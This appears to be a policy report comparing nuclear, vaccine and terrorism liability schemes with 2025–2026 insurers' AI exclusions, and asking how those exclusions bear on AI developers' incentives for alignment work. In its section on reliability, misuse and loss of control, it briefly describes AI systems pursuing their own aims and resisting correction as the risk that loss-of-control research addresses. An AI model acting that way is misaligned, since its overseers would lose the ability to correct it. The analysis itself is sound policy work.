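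Trout dates this estimate to the 1970s, but the premiums are from 1981, when insurers already knew about Three Mile Island. Premiums from 1973 give a fairer test. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, found that they implied an accident of that cost about once every 1,060 reactor-years. The government report implied one every 33,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island happened after about 500. The chance of at least one such accident by then would have been about 38% at the insurers' rate and 1.5% at the government's.

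One accident can discredit the government's figure without showing that the insurers' was accurate. The government's 1 in 20,000 was the chance of a reactor core melting, while insurers cared about anything that would cost them a lot of money. At 1 in 400, a fleet of about 100 reactors would have a major accident every four years on average, yet ANI recorded no comparable claim between 1979 and 2018. Either the insurers were too pessimistic or the reactors became much safer. Trout credits insurers with a good part of the improvement, but the NRC and the owners' institute were inspecting the same plants, so the insurers' effect can't be separated from theirs.

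### Is the cap a subsidy?

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage. Under the American cap, victims of an accident that size would have a right to about 8% of their losses. Congress has promised to consider further relief, so taxpayers or the victims would bear the rest.

Heyes (2002, *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*) objects that private investors choose well only if they face the full consequences of their decisions. The cap's value to them depends on the probability of a very large accident, which nobody can measure. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a $200 billion accident, the damage above the cap averages about $1.8 million per reactor per year, more than the liability premium for a one-reactor site. If the chance is 1 in a million, the average is $180,000.

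Wood points out that abolishing the cap wouldn't make owners pay for everything, because their assets would run out first. Abolishing it would matter most for rich companies. An owner with $20 billion and one reactor could lose all $20 billion without the cap, but with it would pay at most about $166 million for harm to the public.

### Swine flu vaccine, 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that experts feared was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford proposed vaccinating the whole country. The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the vaccine, and the manufacturers wouldn't supply it without protection from liability. Two years earlier a federal appeals court had upheld a verdict against a polio vaccine maker for failing to warn a child's parents of the risk, so a company could be liable even for a vaccine it had made correctly.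 Some of the tens of millions of people vaccinated over a few months would fall ill by coincidence, and insurers expected them to sue too.

In August, Congress made the federal government the defendant in all injury claims. The government could recover the money from a manufacturer only if the company had been at fault, for example through negligence. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. Roughly 4,000 claimants asked for more than $3 billion, and the government paid less than $100 million, or about $2 for each person vaccinated.

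The insurers were right to expect lawsuits, but a modest charge per dose could have covered the cost. It is hard to argue that the federal takeover made the vaccine less safe. The disorder struck about one extra person in every 100,000 vaccinated, so a trial of a few thousand people would almost certainly have missed it. The government paid for injuries, and it was also best placed to limit them because it had ordered the vaccine and could stop the programme.

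### Childhood vaccines, 1986

In the early 1980s parents began suing over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage. Later research gave most of these claims little support, but manufacturers had to defend against them, and most left the market. By the end of 1984 supplies were so short that federal health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses. In 1986 the main remaining maker charged $11.40 a dose and attributed $8 of that to liability.

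The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund that compensates injured children without proof that anyone was at fault. Families have to apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, so vaccine buyers bear the cost. At first the tax varied with the expected injuries, so it was $4.56 for the combined vaccine but 6 cents for a version without the whooping cough component. Since 1997 it has been 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. Neither tax gave a company a lower rate for making a safer vaccine than its rival's.

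Manufacturers stayed, and the vaccines still improved. A whooping cough vaccine with milder side effects replaced the old one for American infants in the late 1990s. Makers could win sales from worried parents and doctors, and the government helped pay for the trials. The act also required doctors to report certain injuries after vaccination, so regulators did the monitoring that an insurer might otherwise have done. In 1999 such reports led the maker of a new rotavirus vaccine to withdraw it about a year after its approval because it could cause bowel obstruction.

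### Terrorism, 2002

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, a form of silent cover. Earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had not led them to price it. The 2001 attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

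In a later article, Trout writes that major construction projects and commercial aviation "ground to a halt" because bank loans often require this insurance. That probably overstates the role of insurance, at least for aviation, since the government had closed American airspace for several days and many passengers avoided flying afterwards.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover again and committed the government to sharing their losses. Under the terms set in later renewals, an insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the types of insurance the Act covers, and the government pays 80% of the rest. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums faces $700 million of claims after an attack large enough to trigger the scheme. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total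 of $300 million, and the government pays $400 million. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover money later through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country.

Building resumed, and insurers began to buy models of terrorism risk, though Trout reports that the underwriters who use them are very unsure of the results. ANI covers terrorism at nuclear reactors because the government reinsures that risk under the same scheme. Without that reinsurance, ANI would probably go back to a single limit shared by all its customers, as it did after the 2001 attacks.

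### Who still had a reason to prevent harm?

| Scheme | What the company at fault still lost | Did a better safety record cut its costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Its reactor, up to insurance limits, and an equal share of the second layer | Slightly, through the ANI premium |
| Swine flu vaccine | Nothing, unless it had been at fault | No |
| Childhood vaccines | Sales, and some remaining lawsuits | No |
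| Terrorism | The attackers are at fault, but insurers keep a large first loss | Sometimes, if the insurer rewards security measures |

Nuclear owners had the strongest reasons for care, only some of which came from Price-Anderson. A reactor accident that harms the neighbours almost always ruins the plant first, so the owner would lose a great deal under any liability law. A vaccine that injures one child in 100,000 costs its maker nothing directly, so if the maker doesn't pay for injuries, preventing them depends almost entirely on regulators and on buyers who can tell a safer vaccine from a riskier one.

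The terrorism scheme splits the loss differently. Each insurer pays a first loss that is large for its size, and the government then pays most of the rest. This gives the insurer a reason to avoid covering too many buildings in one district. It has less reason to worry about an attack that would bring claims of ten times its first loss, although losses of that kind drove insurers out of the market in 2001.

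## What are insurers excluding about AI, and what cover do developers have?

In 2025 and 2026 American insurers introduced two kinds of AI exclusion. Standard clauses for general liability policies exclude harm from generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Some insurers' own clauses for directors' and professional policies exclude almost any claim that involves AI. These clauses mostly affect deployers, the businesses that use AI in their work or products. The older problem for developers, the companies that train the models, is that insurers won't sell them enough cover for the losses they could cause.

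### Three optional clauses

ISO, which drafts the wording most American insurers use, published six generative AI forms in July 2025, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026). Insurers could add them to policies from January 2026. Three have drawn the most interest:

| Form | What the insurer stops covering if generative AI is involved |
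|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and finished work |

"Personal and advertising injury" is the policy's term for harms such as defamation, invasion of privacy and the use of someone else's advertising ideas. An insurer that worries only about AI-written advertisements can attach CG 40 48 and still cover physical injuries such as broken bones. Insurers can also choose not to attach any of the forms.

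The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that has been trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. This includes a chatbot built on a language model, but not a phone menu that plays recorded answers, because the menu wasn't trained on data.

It is harder to say whether some other systems count as generative. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a camera system that inspects goods on a production line and passes a whole defective batch before anyone notices. Lyons uses the example to explain why AI worries insurers, who could face thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. The system produces no text or images, but an insurer could argue that its decision on each item is a "response". If a court decided that the system wasn't generative, the standard clauses wouldn't exclude a loss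 that insurers particularly fear.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for three kinds of policy. Directors' and officers' policies cover managers sued over how they ran the company. Professional policies, also called errors and omissions policies, cover mistakes in a firm's services. Fiduciary policies cover the people who run staff pension and benefit plans.

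According to Carrier Management, the clause excludes claims over the use or development of AI, the company's AI policies and procedures, and any breach of a legal duty concerning AI. It also excludes claims over a failure to recognise content that someone else made with AI. An accountant who never used AI could therefore lose cover for relying on a bank statement that someone else forged with it.

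Lathrop GPM, a law firm that advises policyholders, says exclusions of this kind can also remove cover for claims over chatbot statements, investigations by regulators, and what a company tells investors about its AI. Regulators and investors often want a company to discuss its AI, and a shareholder who finds the discussion misleading could then bring an uninsured claim.

These exclusions can also take effect faster than the standard ones. General liability policies are usually occurrence policies, so if a chatbot injured someone in November 2025, that year's policy would cover the claim even if it arrived in 2028. Directors' and professional policies are usually claims-made, meaning they cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. Suppose a company exaggerated its AI's abilities in 2024, renewed its directors' policy with an absolute exclusion in March 2026, and faced a shareholder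 suit that June. The 2024 policy would no longer apply and the 2026 policy would exclude the claim, so the company would have no cover unless it had warned an earlier insurer that a claim was likely.

### When does an injury "arise out of" AI?

The standard clauses exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Many American courts read this phrase as requiring only some causal connection, though some courts read it more narrowly in an exclusion than in a clause that grants cover.

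Suppose a chatbot on a hardware shop's website tells a customer that a ladder rated for 100 kilograms will hold 150. She falls, breaks a hip and sues the shop for $400,000. Without an AI exclusion, the shop's general liability insurer would hire lawyers and pay any damages up to the limit. With CG 40 47, the insurer would do neither. With CG 40 48, the shop would still be covered, because a broken hip isn't an advertising injury. CG 35 08 would matter only if the shop bought its products cover separately. In that case it would probably remove cover for the claim, since the standard policy treats instructions for using a product as part of the product.

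Small changes to the story make the result less certain:

- An employee asks an AI model to draft a safety leaflet, and the manager approves it without noticing the wrong weight. Generative AI produced the error, but a person was supposed to catch it. The customer may not know that AI was involved, and if her complaint doesn't mention it, the insurer would probably have to start defending the shop.
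- The chatbot describes the ladder correctly, but a rung has a manufacturing crack and breaks. She might never have bought that ladder without the chatbot's recommendation, so a very loose reading excludes the claim. A court that wants the AI to have contributed to the fall would leave it covered.
- The customer asks an AI model on her own phone how to use the ladder, and it gives her bad advice. The shop has used no AI at all, but read literally, the clause still applies.

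Rosanes warns that a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim. This depends on whether the estimate contributed to the loss. If the AI undercounted the bolts for a deck that then collapsed, the link is clear, but if it only misjudged the price, the collapse had nothing to do with AI. Estimating was the most common use of AI among contractors in a survey that Rosanes cites, at 24%.

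When Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, spoke to Claims Journal, no leading case had settled what the new clauses mean. Courts will probably disagree about them, as they did about whether carbon monoxide counts as pollution. New Jersey's courts held insurers to what they had told regulators about their pollution exclusions. Insurers are now explaining their AI clauses to the same state regulators, so those filings could later decide claims.

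Lathrop GPM also sees an argument for policyholders whose policies have no AI clause. If insurers need a new exclusion to remove AI claims, the old wording presumably covered them. Insurers could reply that the new clauses only clarify what they always meant, as they told regulators about pollution exclusions in 1970.

### How much cover do the clauses remove?

The absolute exclusions probably remove more cover for today's lawsuits than the standard clauses do. McMullin told Claims Journal that most AI litigation so far concerns intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and investors' complaints. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that about 23% of the cases alleged patent or copyright infringement. The standard general liability policy already excludes most of those infringement claims, apart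 from copyright infringement in the policyholder's own advertising. The study's data came from Testudo, which underwrites AI insurance and so benefits if businesses worry about lawsuits.

Which policy responds depends on what the claimant alleges more than on the technology, as Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains. The law firm's point is easiest to see with the hardware shop, which could face several claims over its AI tools:

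| Claim against the shop | Policy that would usually respond | Exclusion that could remove the cover |
|---|---|---|
| A customer falls after bad advice | General liability | CG 40 47 |
| The chatbot defames a rival shop | General liability | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |
| A hacker uses the chatbot to steal customer data | Cyber | Usually none so far |
| An AI hiring tool rejects older applicants | Employment practices | An absolute exclusion |
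| Shareholders say the directors ignored warnings about the chatbot | Directors' and officers' | An absolute exclusion |

Fenwick calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for now, because many insurers treat AI as another way to commit familiar crimes. Some have added wording to confirm that they cover fraud with deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. But a cyber policy won't pay for a physical injury such as a broken hip. If a business's insurers each narrow their own policy, the business can hold several policies and still have no cover for a particular event.

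### Forms filed and forms in use

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state regulators' records and found 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. New supporting filings peaked at 413 in February. Of the total, 2,369 were already in force, so insurers could use them. Rosanes, who reported the figures in August, adds that 3,955 of the filings were for types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

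The number of filings in force doesn't measure how many insurers made them or how many policies contain an exclusion. If each record represents one insurer's clause for one type of policy in one state, an insurer that files for five types of policy in all 50 jurisdictions creates 250 records. Ten insurers could then account for nearly all the filings in force, but so could several hundred insurers with a few filings each. A business trying to avoid the exclusion would face a very different market in each case.

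Nobody seems to know how often insurers attach the clauses. Verisk's Joe Lam told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected insurers to use the filed clauses, but thought the extent might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. An insurer could attach a clause only to customers it considered risky. McMullin thought some insurers would hold back from using them. AI is now part of so much ordinary work that a broad exclusion could drive customers to a competitor, which might prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium.

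Counting filings can also understate how much cover insurers have withdrawn. Insurers in the surplus lines market, which takes customers that ordinary licensed insurers turn down, generally don't have to file their forms. Fenwick reports that other insurers have narrowed cover without a labelled AI exclusion, by changing definitions, asking new questions on application forms or reading existing limits more strictly. A policyholder may discover such a change only after making a claim.

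Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some British insurers were replacing implied AI cover with explicit wording across the main types of commercial policy, while American insurers remained focused on exclusions. Explicit cover is clearer for the customer, but it isn't always wider. A policy that once covered AI because it didn't mention it might now cover only the situations it lists.

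### Buying the cover back

A business that loses AI cover can sometimes buy it separately. Some insurers sell add-ons to existing policies that cover named AI risks, and others sell stand-alone AI policies. Fenwick describes both as early-stage and not yet widely used. Insurers have little loss history to price from, and a list of named risks can leave gaps. If the hardware shop bought a policy covering customers' financial losses from inaccurate AI answers, the policy wouldn't pay for the broken hip.

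According to Rosanes, no "admitted" product fills the gap left by the standard exclusions. Admitted products come from state-licensed insurers, and if one of those insurers fails, a state guarantee fund usually pays at least part of a claim. A small business that wants AI cover may therefore have to buy it from a surplus lines insurer, without that protection.

The closest precedent is cyber insurance. About twenty years ago, Lyons writes, insurers found that ordinary policies were covering data breaches they had never priced. They added exclusions, and a large market in separate cyber policies developed. Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy a separate cyber policy when ISO addressed cyber risk in its standard wording, whereas ISO introduced its AI exclusions before replacement cover was available. AI cover may still develop as cyber cover did, but pollution is also a precedent,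 and separate pollution policies were too expensive for most small firms.

Larger companies can use a captive, an insurer they own. Fenwick suggests a captive policy that covers losses the company's ordinary policies don't pay because of an AI exclusion or a low limit. Without reinsurance, though, the company is still paying for its own losses.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that the gap could hold back the use of AI. It cites Iran's oil exports as a parallel, which fell sharply when tankers couldn't get insurance and so couldn't unload. The comparison seems weak for most deployers, because a shop can run a chatbot without showing anyone that it has AI insurance. Adoption is more likely to slow where customers or lenders ask for proof of cover, as regulators did with hazardous waste sites.

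### What developers had before the exclusions took effect

In October 2025, about three months before insurers could use the ISO forms, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. According to Dey's summary for Reuters, people familiar with OpenAI's policy said it had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but another person said the figure was much lower. All agreed that the cover fell far short of what the company might need. Reuters couldn't confirm the report.

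A case against Anthropic had already made the size of the gap clear. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate collections (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, 2025). That is five times the highest figure given for OpenAI's cover. The suit concerned how Anthropic had obtained data, not how a model had behaved, so insurers can learn from it how much a class action against a developer can cost, but little about the cost of an accident.

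Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that the industry broadly lacked "enough capacity" for model providers. Aon makes money by arranging insurance, so it has little to gain from saying that customers can't buy it. Developers are hard to insure because there are so few of them and one event could affect them all. Suppose ten developers each paid $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover. Insurers would collect $200 million a year, so one full claim would use up five years of premiums. A court ruling that made all ten liable for how they trained their models would cost insurers $10 billion, or fifty years of premiums.

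OpenAI considered insuring itself by setting aside investors' money, and discussed creating a captive, an insurer that it would own. A captive would keep the money separate from the rest of the business, which might reassure people with claims against OpenAI. It wouldn't bring in much outside money unless reinsurers agreed to share the risk, and their reluctance to do so is part of why AI cover is hard to get.

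### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also questions whether insurers have the expertise.

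Companies have a legal reason to list even remote dangers in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over a serious risk left out. Anthropic also commits itself to very little by writing "may". The warning is still believable, since it matches what Aon's Kalinich had said a year earlier and how insurers have acted before. In 1957 the insurance industry could raise only $60 million to cover a nuclear accident that might have cost far more.

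Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities in Anthropic's sales contracts. These are promises to cover another party's losses from certain claims without an upper limit. Suppose 2,000 business customers each faced a $1 million suit that their indemnity covered. One customer's insurer could manage a single suit, but together the suits would cost Anthropic $2 billion.

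Exclusions could make customers want more indemnities from AI developers. Lathrop GPM advises businesses to revisit their contracts with AI vendors to deal with uninsured risks. If they succeed in shifting those risks, developers will take on part of the loss that insurers have dropped. But developers' indemnities typically cover copyright and other intellectual property claims, so one probably wouldn't help the hardware shop with the broken-hip claim. A shop using a cheap subscription also has little power to negotiate a better indemnity.

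Sellers also reports that insurance didn't fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic could easily afford the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The settlement is a little over 1% of that. The $131 billion is about eight times the $16.3 billion that American reactor owners and their insurers would together provide after a nuclear accident, though it would not cover a disaster that cost as much as Fukushima. Anthropic also needs money for roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power.

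There is less public information about OpenAI. The company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 and said it hadn't decided when to sell shares, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Because the draft is confidential, the disputed figure from 2025 remains the main public indication of how much insurance OpenAI has.

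### Would developers gain if insurers dropped the clauses?

Developers would gain little if insurers removed the exclusions. Suppose a developer has a general liability policy with a $1 million limit and an umbrella policy that adds $25 million above it. If both carry the standard exclusion, the developer loses at most $26 million of cover for any one AI accident, which is less than 2% of what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors who sued it. Removing the exclusions would restore that cover, but it wouldn't persuade any insurer to offer $1 billion. Developers were also already short of cover in October 2025, before any policy could carry the ISO forms. Insurers had begun filing the forms with regulators by then, so the exclusions and the shortage may reflect the same worries about AI. But the exclusions are wording in a very large number of small policies, whereas the shortage is of capital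 to insure a few very large customers.

The absolute exclusions would matter more to AI developers than to other companies if insurers applied them. A hardware shop with such a clause in its directors' policy would still be covered for most of what its directors do. Almost everything Anthropic's directors do involves AI, so the same clause would remove nearly all their cover. An insurer that wants Anthropic's business has to cover AI claims and charge for them. That may be one reason for the rising cost of directors' insurance that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus.

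## What would AI exclusions do to developers' incentives for alignment work?

Exclusions would probably change the largest developers' incentives very little, because the cover they remove is tiny compared with what those companies could lose. Exclusions could matter more to small developers, and to businesses that use AI, which would have to pay for errors their insurers used to cover. Most of this is inference from theory and other industries. Nobody seems to have measured any effect on alignment work, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend.

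### What a $300 million policy changes

Suppose alignment work would cut a developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. These figures are invented, because nobody can yet measure how much a piece of alignment work lowers such a risk. As with the chemical plant's containment system, the work makes financial sense if it costs less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the loss the company itself would bear.

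Suppose alignment work prevents an average of $10 million a year in damage from a disaster the size of NotPetya, the 2017 cyberattack that cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, according to Trout. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus in October 2026, so it could pay for all the damage. If it were liable for all of it, the work would be worth $10 million a year to the company.

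If the company had a $300 million policy, the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover, at a fixed premium, it would bear $9.7 billion of the damage, and the work would be worth $9.7 million a year to it. An exclusion would raise that value by 3%, to $10 million, so it would change the company's decision only on work costing between $9.7 million and $10 million.

The result is very different for a disaster the size of the Covid pandemic, which Trout estimates would cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion. The same alignment work would save society an average of $16 billion a year, but it would be worth only $131 million a year to a developer with $131 billion, which can't lose more than it has. If the work cost $1 billion a year, the company would lose money on it, although society would gain $16 for every dollar spent. Insurance doesn't affect this decision, because the company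 would lose everything with or without it. The policy would only give the victims another $300 million, about 0.002% of their losses.

Whether a developer counts as a rich or poor owner in the theory's four cases therefore depends on the size of the accident. Anthropic is a rich owner for a $10 billion accident and a poor one for a $16 trillion accident.

### Share value, and a developer with $30 million

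Anthropic's owners could lose far more than the company's cash. Its share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders were also due to sell in the offering, so the company may not have received all of that, but its cash could now be as high as $212 billion. Its shares were worth a total of $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, as Bhuiyan (2026) reports in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. If a disaster wiped out the shares, their holders would lose all of that, so the work would be worth $1.3 billion a year to them. This is ten times the figure for cash alone, but still only 8% of the gain to society.

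A smaller accident could also cost shareholders much more than the damages. If the $10 billion disaster cut the share price by a tenth, shareholders would lose $130 billion. Preventing it would be worth $130 million a year, and losing the $300 million of insurance coverage would raise that by 0.2%.

The table adds a small developer that owns $30 million and has a $25 million policy. It ignores premiums.

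| What the developer could lose | Size of the disaster | Yearly gain to society | Yearly gain to the developer without cover | Yearly gain to the developer with cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cash, $131 billion | $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $9.7 million |
| Anthropic's cash, $131 billion | $16 trillion | $16 billion | $131 million | $131 million |
| Anthropic's share value, $1.3 trillion | $16 trillion | $16 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
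| Small developer's assets, $30 million | $10 billion | $10 million | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The small developer has almost no financial reason to prevent a disaster, and an exclusion doesn't change this. But an exclusion can give it a reason to prevent everyday accidents. Suppose its coding agent has a 20% chance each year of deleting a customer's data and causing a $5 million claim, and better testing would halve that chance. Without insurance, the testing would save the developer an average of $500,000 a year, but with full cover at a fixed premium it would save nothing. An exclusion would therefore give this developer a good reason to improve its testing, unless its insurer had already offered a discount for doing so.

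In his 2025 article, Trout applied a related test, asking whether each developer could pay $20 billion in damages, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought several start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. His doubt about Anthropic is now out of date. The company had raised $32 billion when the Financial Times reported on developers' insurance in October 2025, according to Semafor, and $141 billion a year later.

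Trout concluded even then that a lack of assets was not the main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. This is only an intuition, but developers' leaders do talk about stakes that no insurance policy could affect. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who believes that already has a strong personal reason to do alignment work, so if his company does too little of it, insurance is probably not the cause.

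### Harm that never becomes a bill

So far the victims have won every case. In practice the developer's side of the calculation is closer to

x < Δp × q × min(D, W)

where x is the yearly cost of the work, Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of a disaster, q is the chance that the victims can hold the developer liable, D is the damage, and W is the most the developer can lose. In the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the commenters objected that the report treated insurance as useful even without liability. A company that victims can't sue has no liability to insure, and so nothing to gain from a lower premium.

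For AI, q could be small. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses a chatbot to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Suppose victims of the $10 billion attack could prove the developer's responsibility one time in ten. The alignment work would then be worth $1 million a year to the company, and the exclusion would add $30,000. Trout thinks courts are also unlikely to hold developers liable for harm from many AI systems interacting, because nobody could show which system caused it.

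The upper limit, W, creates a less obvious problem. Once damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. For example, some alignment work might leave the chance of a $16 trillion disaster at 0.2% a year but limit the damage to $8 trillion, perhaps by making the system easier to shut down. That would save society $16 billion a year on average, but the developer would gain nothing because it would go bankrupt either way.

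AI exclusions may also rule out some losses that policies don't cover anyway. Trout thinks policies almost certainly already exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An attack on a power grid could be excluded as a war-like act or an infrastructure failure even without an AI exclusion.

### Reliability, misuse and loss of control

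Different kinds of alignment work have different benefits. Making a product reliable, for example by stopping a chatbot from inventing refund policies, mostly benefits the developer's own customers. Trout argues that competition already rewards this work, since a developer that stopped its models from inventing answers would win business from its rivals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, academics and AI company staff, describes steady gains in published tests of honesty and helpfulness across several generations of models by mid-2026. Most of those gains came before insurers could use the standard exclusions, so they can't be a response to the exclusions.

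Competition rewards some kinds of reliability more than others. Trout and colleagues find that AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own, are becoming capable faster than they are becoming consistent or predictable. Their errors are also getting more serious. They included false refund promises in 2022, and lawsuits over deaths followed in 2025. Customers seem to prioritize capability, and developers may be responding to that demand.

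Safeguards against misuse have a weaker commercial case. When a developer stops a stranger from using its model to write malware, the stranger's potential victims benefit. The developer's business customers gain nothing directly, and they lose a little if the safeguard also blocks some of their harmless requests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A developer that released such a model without good safeguards could cause enormous damage to companies it had never dealt with.

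EconoFact notes that an insurer may struggle to apply an AI exclusion if it can't prove that AI played a part in the incident. A hacked company might then still collect from its own insurer, while the developer pays nothing because nobody can connect it to the attack.

Developers have the least incentive to fund research on loss of control, in which a system pursues its own aims and resists correction. This research mainly lowers the chance of something that has never happened, and rivals share the benefit. Suppose five developers are each worth $1.3 trillion, and a $2 billion-a-year research programme would cut each one's yearly chance of a ruinous disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Each developer would gain an expected $1.3 billion a year, so none would pay for the programme alone, although together they would gain $6.5 billion.

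The programme would be worth paying for alone if a developer could keep the results to itself, but research results are hard to keep private. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers can take what they know with them. A contributor to the Institute for Law & AI's blog, who wants liability to be central to AI governance, accepts that liability alone can't solve the problem of competitors benefiting from research they didn't fund. An exclusion can't solve it either, since it only makes each developer bear a little more of its own damages.

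Some research of this kind does earn money. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as safety research and is now central to commercial chatbots. Trout expects developers to keep refining such methods but to neglect exploratory work with no foreseeable product. He cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. This evidence is only suggestive, because the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than companies' spending, and the examples date from before the exclusions.

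### Pressure from customers who have lost their cover

The strongest effect on developers may come through their customers. Suppose 10,000 businesses use a developer's model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $500,000 claim caused by the model. If their insurers cover this silently, the businesses bear little of the loss, so they have little reason to pay extra for a safer model. After an exclusion, each business bears an average loss of $5,000 a year. A model that halved the risk would be worth an extra $2,500 a year to each business, or $25 million in total. That is more than 80 times the $0.3 million added to the developer's incentive when it lost its own policy in the NotPetya example.

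The businesses might not react this way. Trout argues that business customers find it very hard to judge the risks of an AI system, which is complex, changes quickly and has been trained on data they can't see. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a dissatisfied customer has few alternatives. $2,500 is also a small sum for a business that saves far more by using the most capable model.

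Businesses that lose insurance could also use AI less, as CSIS expects. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, 60% of business leaders said they had already deliberately slowed their use of AI over worries about errors. The survey shows that these worries reduce developers' sales, which gives developers a reason to fix errors. But it doesn't compare businesses with and without cover, so it doesn't show that losing insurance would slow them further.

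This pressure would affect only part of alignment work. Customers would push for fewer mistakes in the tasks they pay for, but they would have little reason to pay for research on disasters that would mostly hurt other people, and an exclusion would not change that.

### Would insurers have checked the developers' work?

An exclusion can do harm if it removes an insurer that was keeping its customer safe, but there is little sign that ordinary insurers were doing this with AI. CSIS describes insurers as unable to see which models their customers run, how they use them or whether the safeguards they mention exist. In a survey of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature way of governing AI agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only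 weak evidence that underwriters weren't looking closely.

Exclusions could increase scrutiny by sending customers to specialist insurers. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven products in June 2026. Munich Re tested an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, and Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before selling a policy. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is a large amount for the developer with $30 million but trivial for Anthropic.

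Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites cyber insurance as a precedent. In the 2010s, insurers became worried about cyberattacks, and safety measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, became standard. But insurers could demand these measures only from companies they were still willing to insure.

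Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff read the cyber record much more pessimistically, and think AI will be harder still. They describe four problems:

- Insurers had little data, because companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment, took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.
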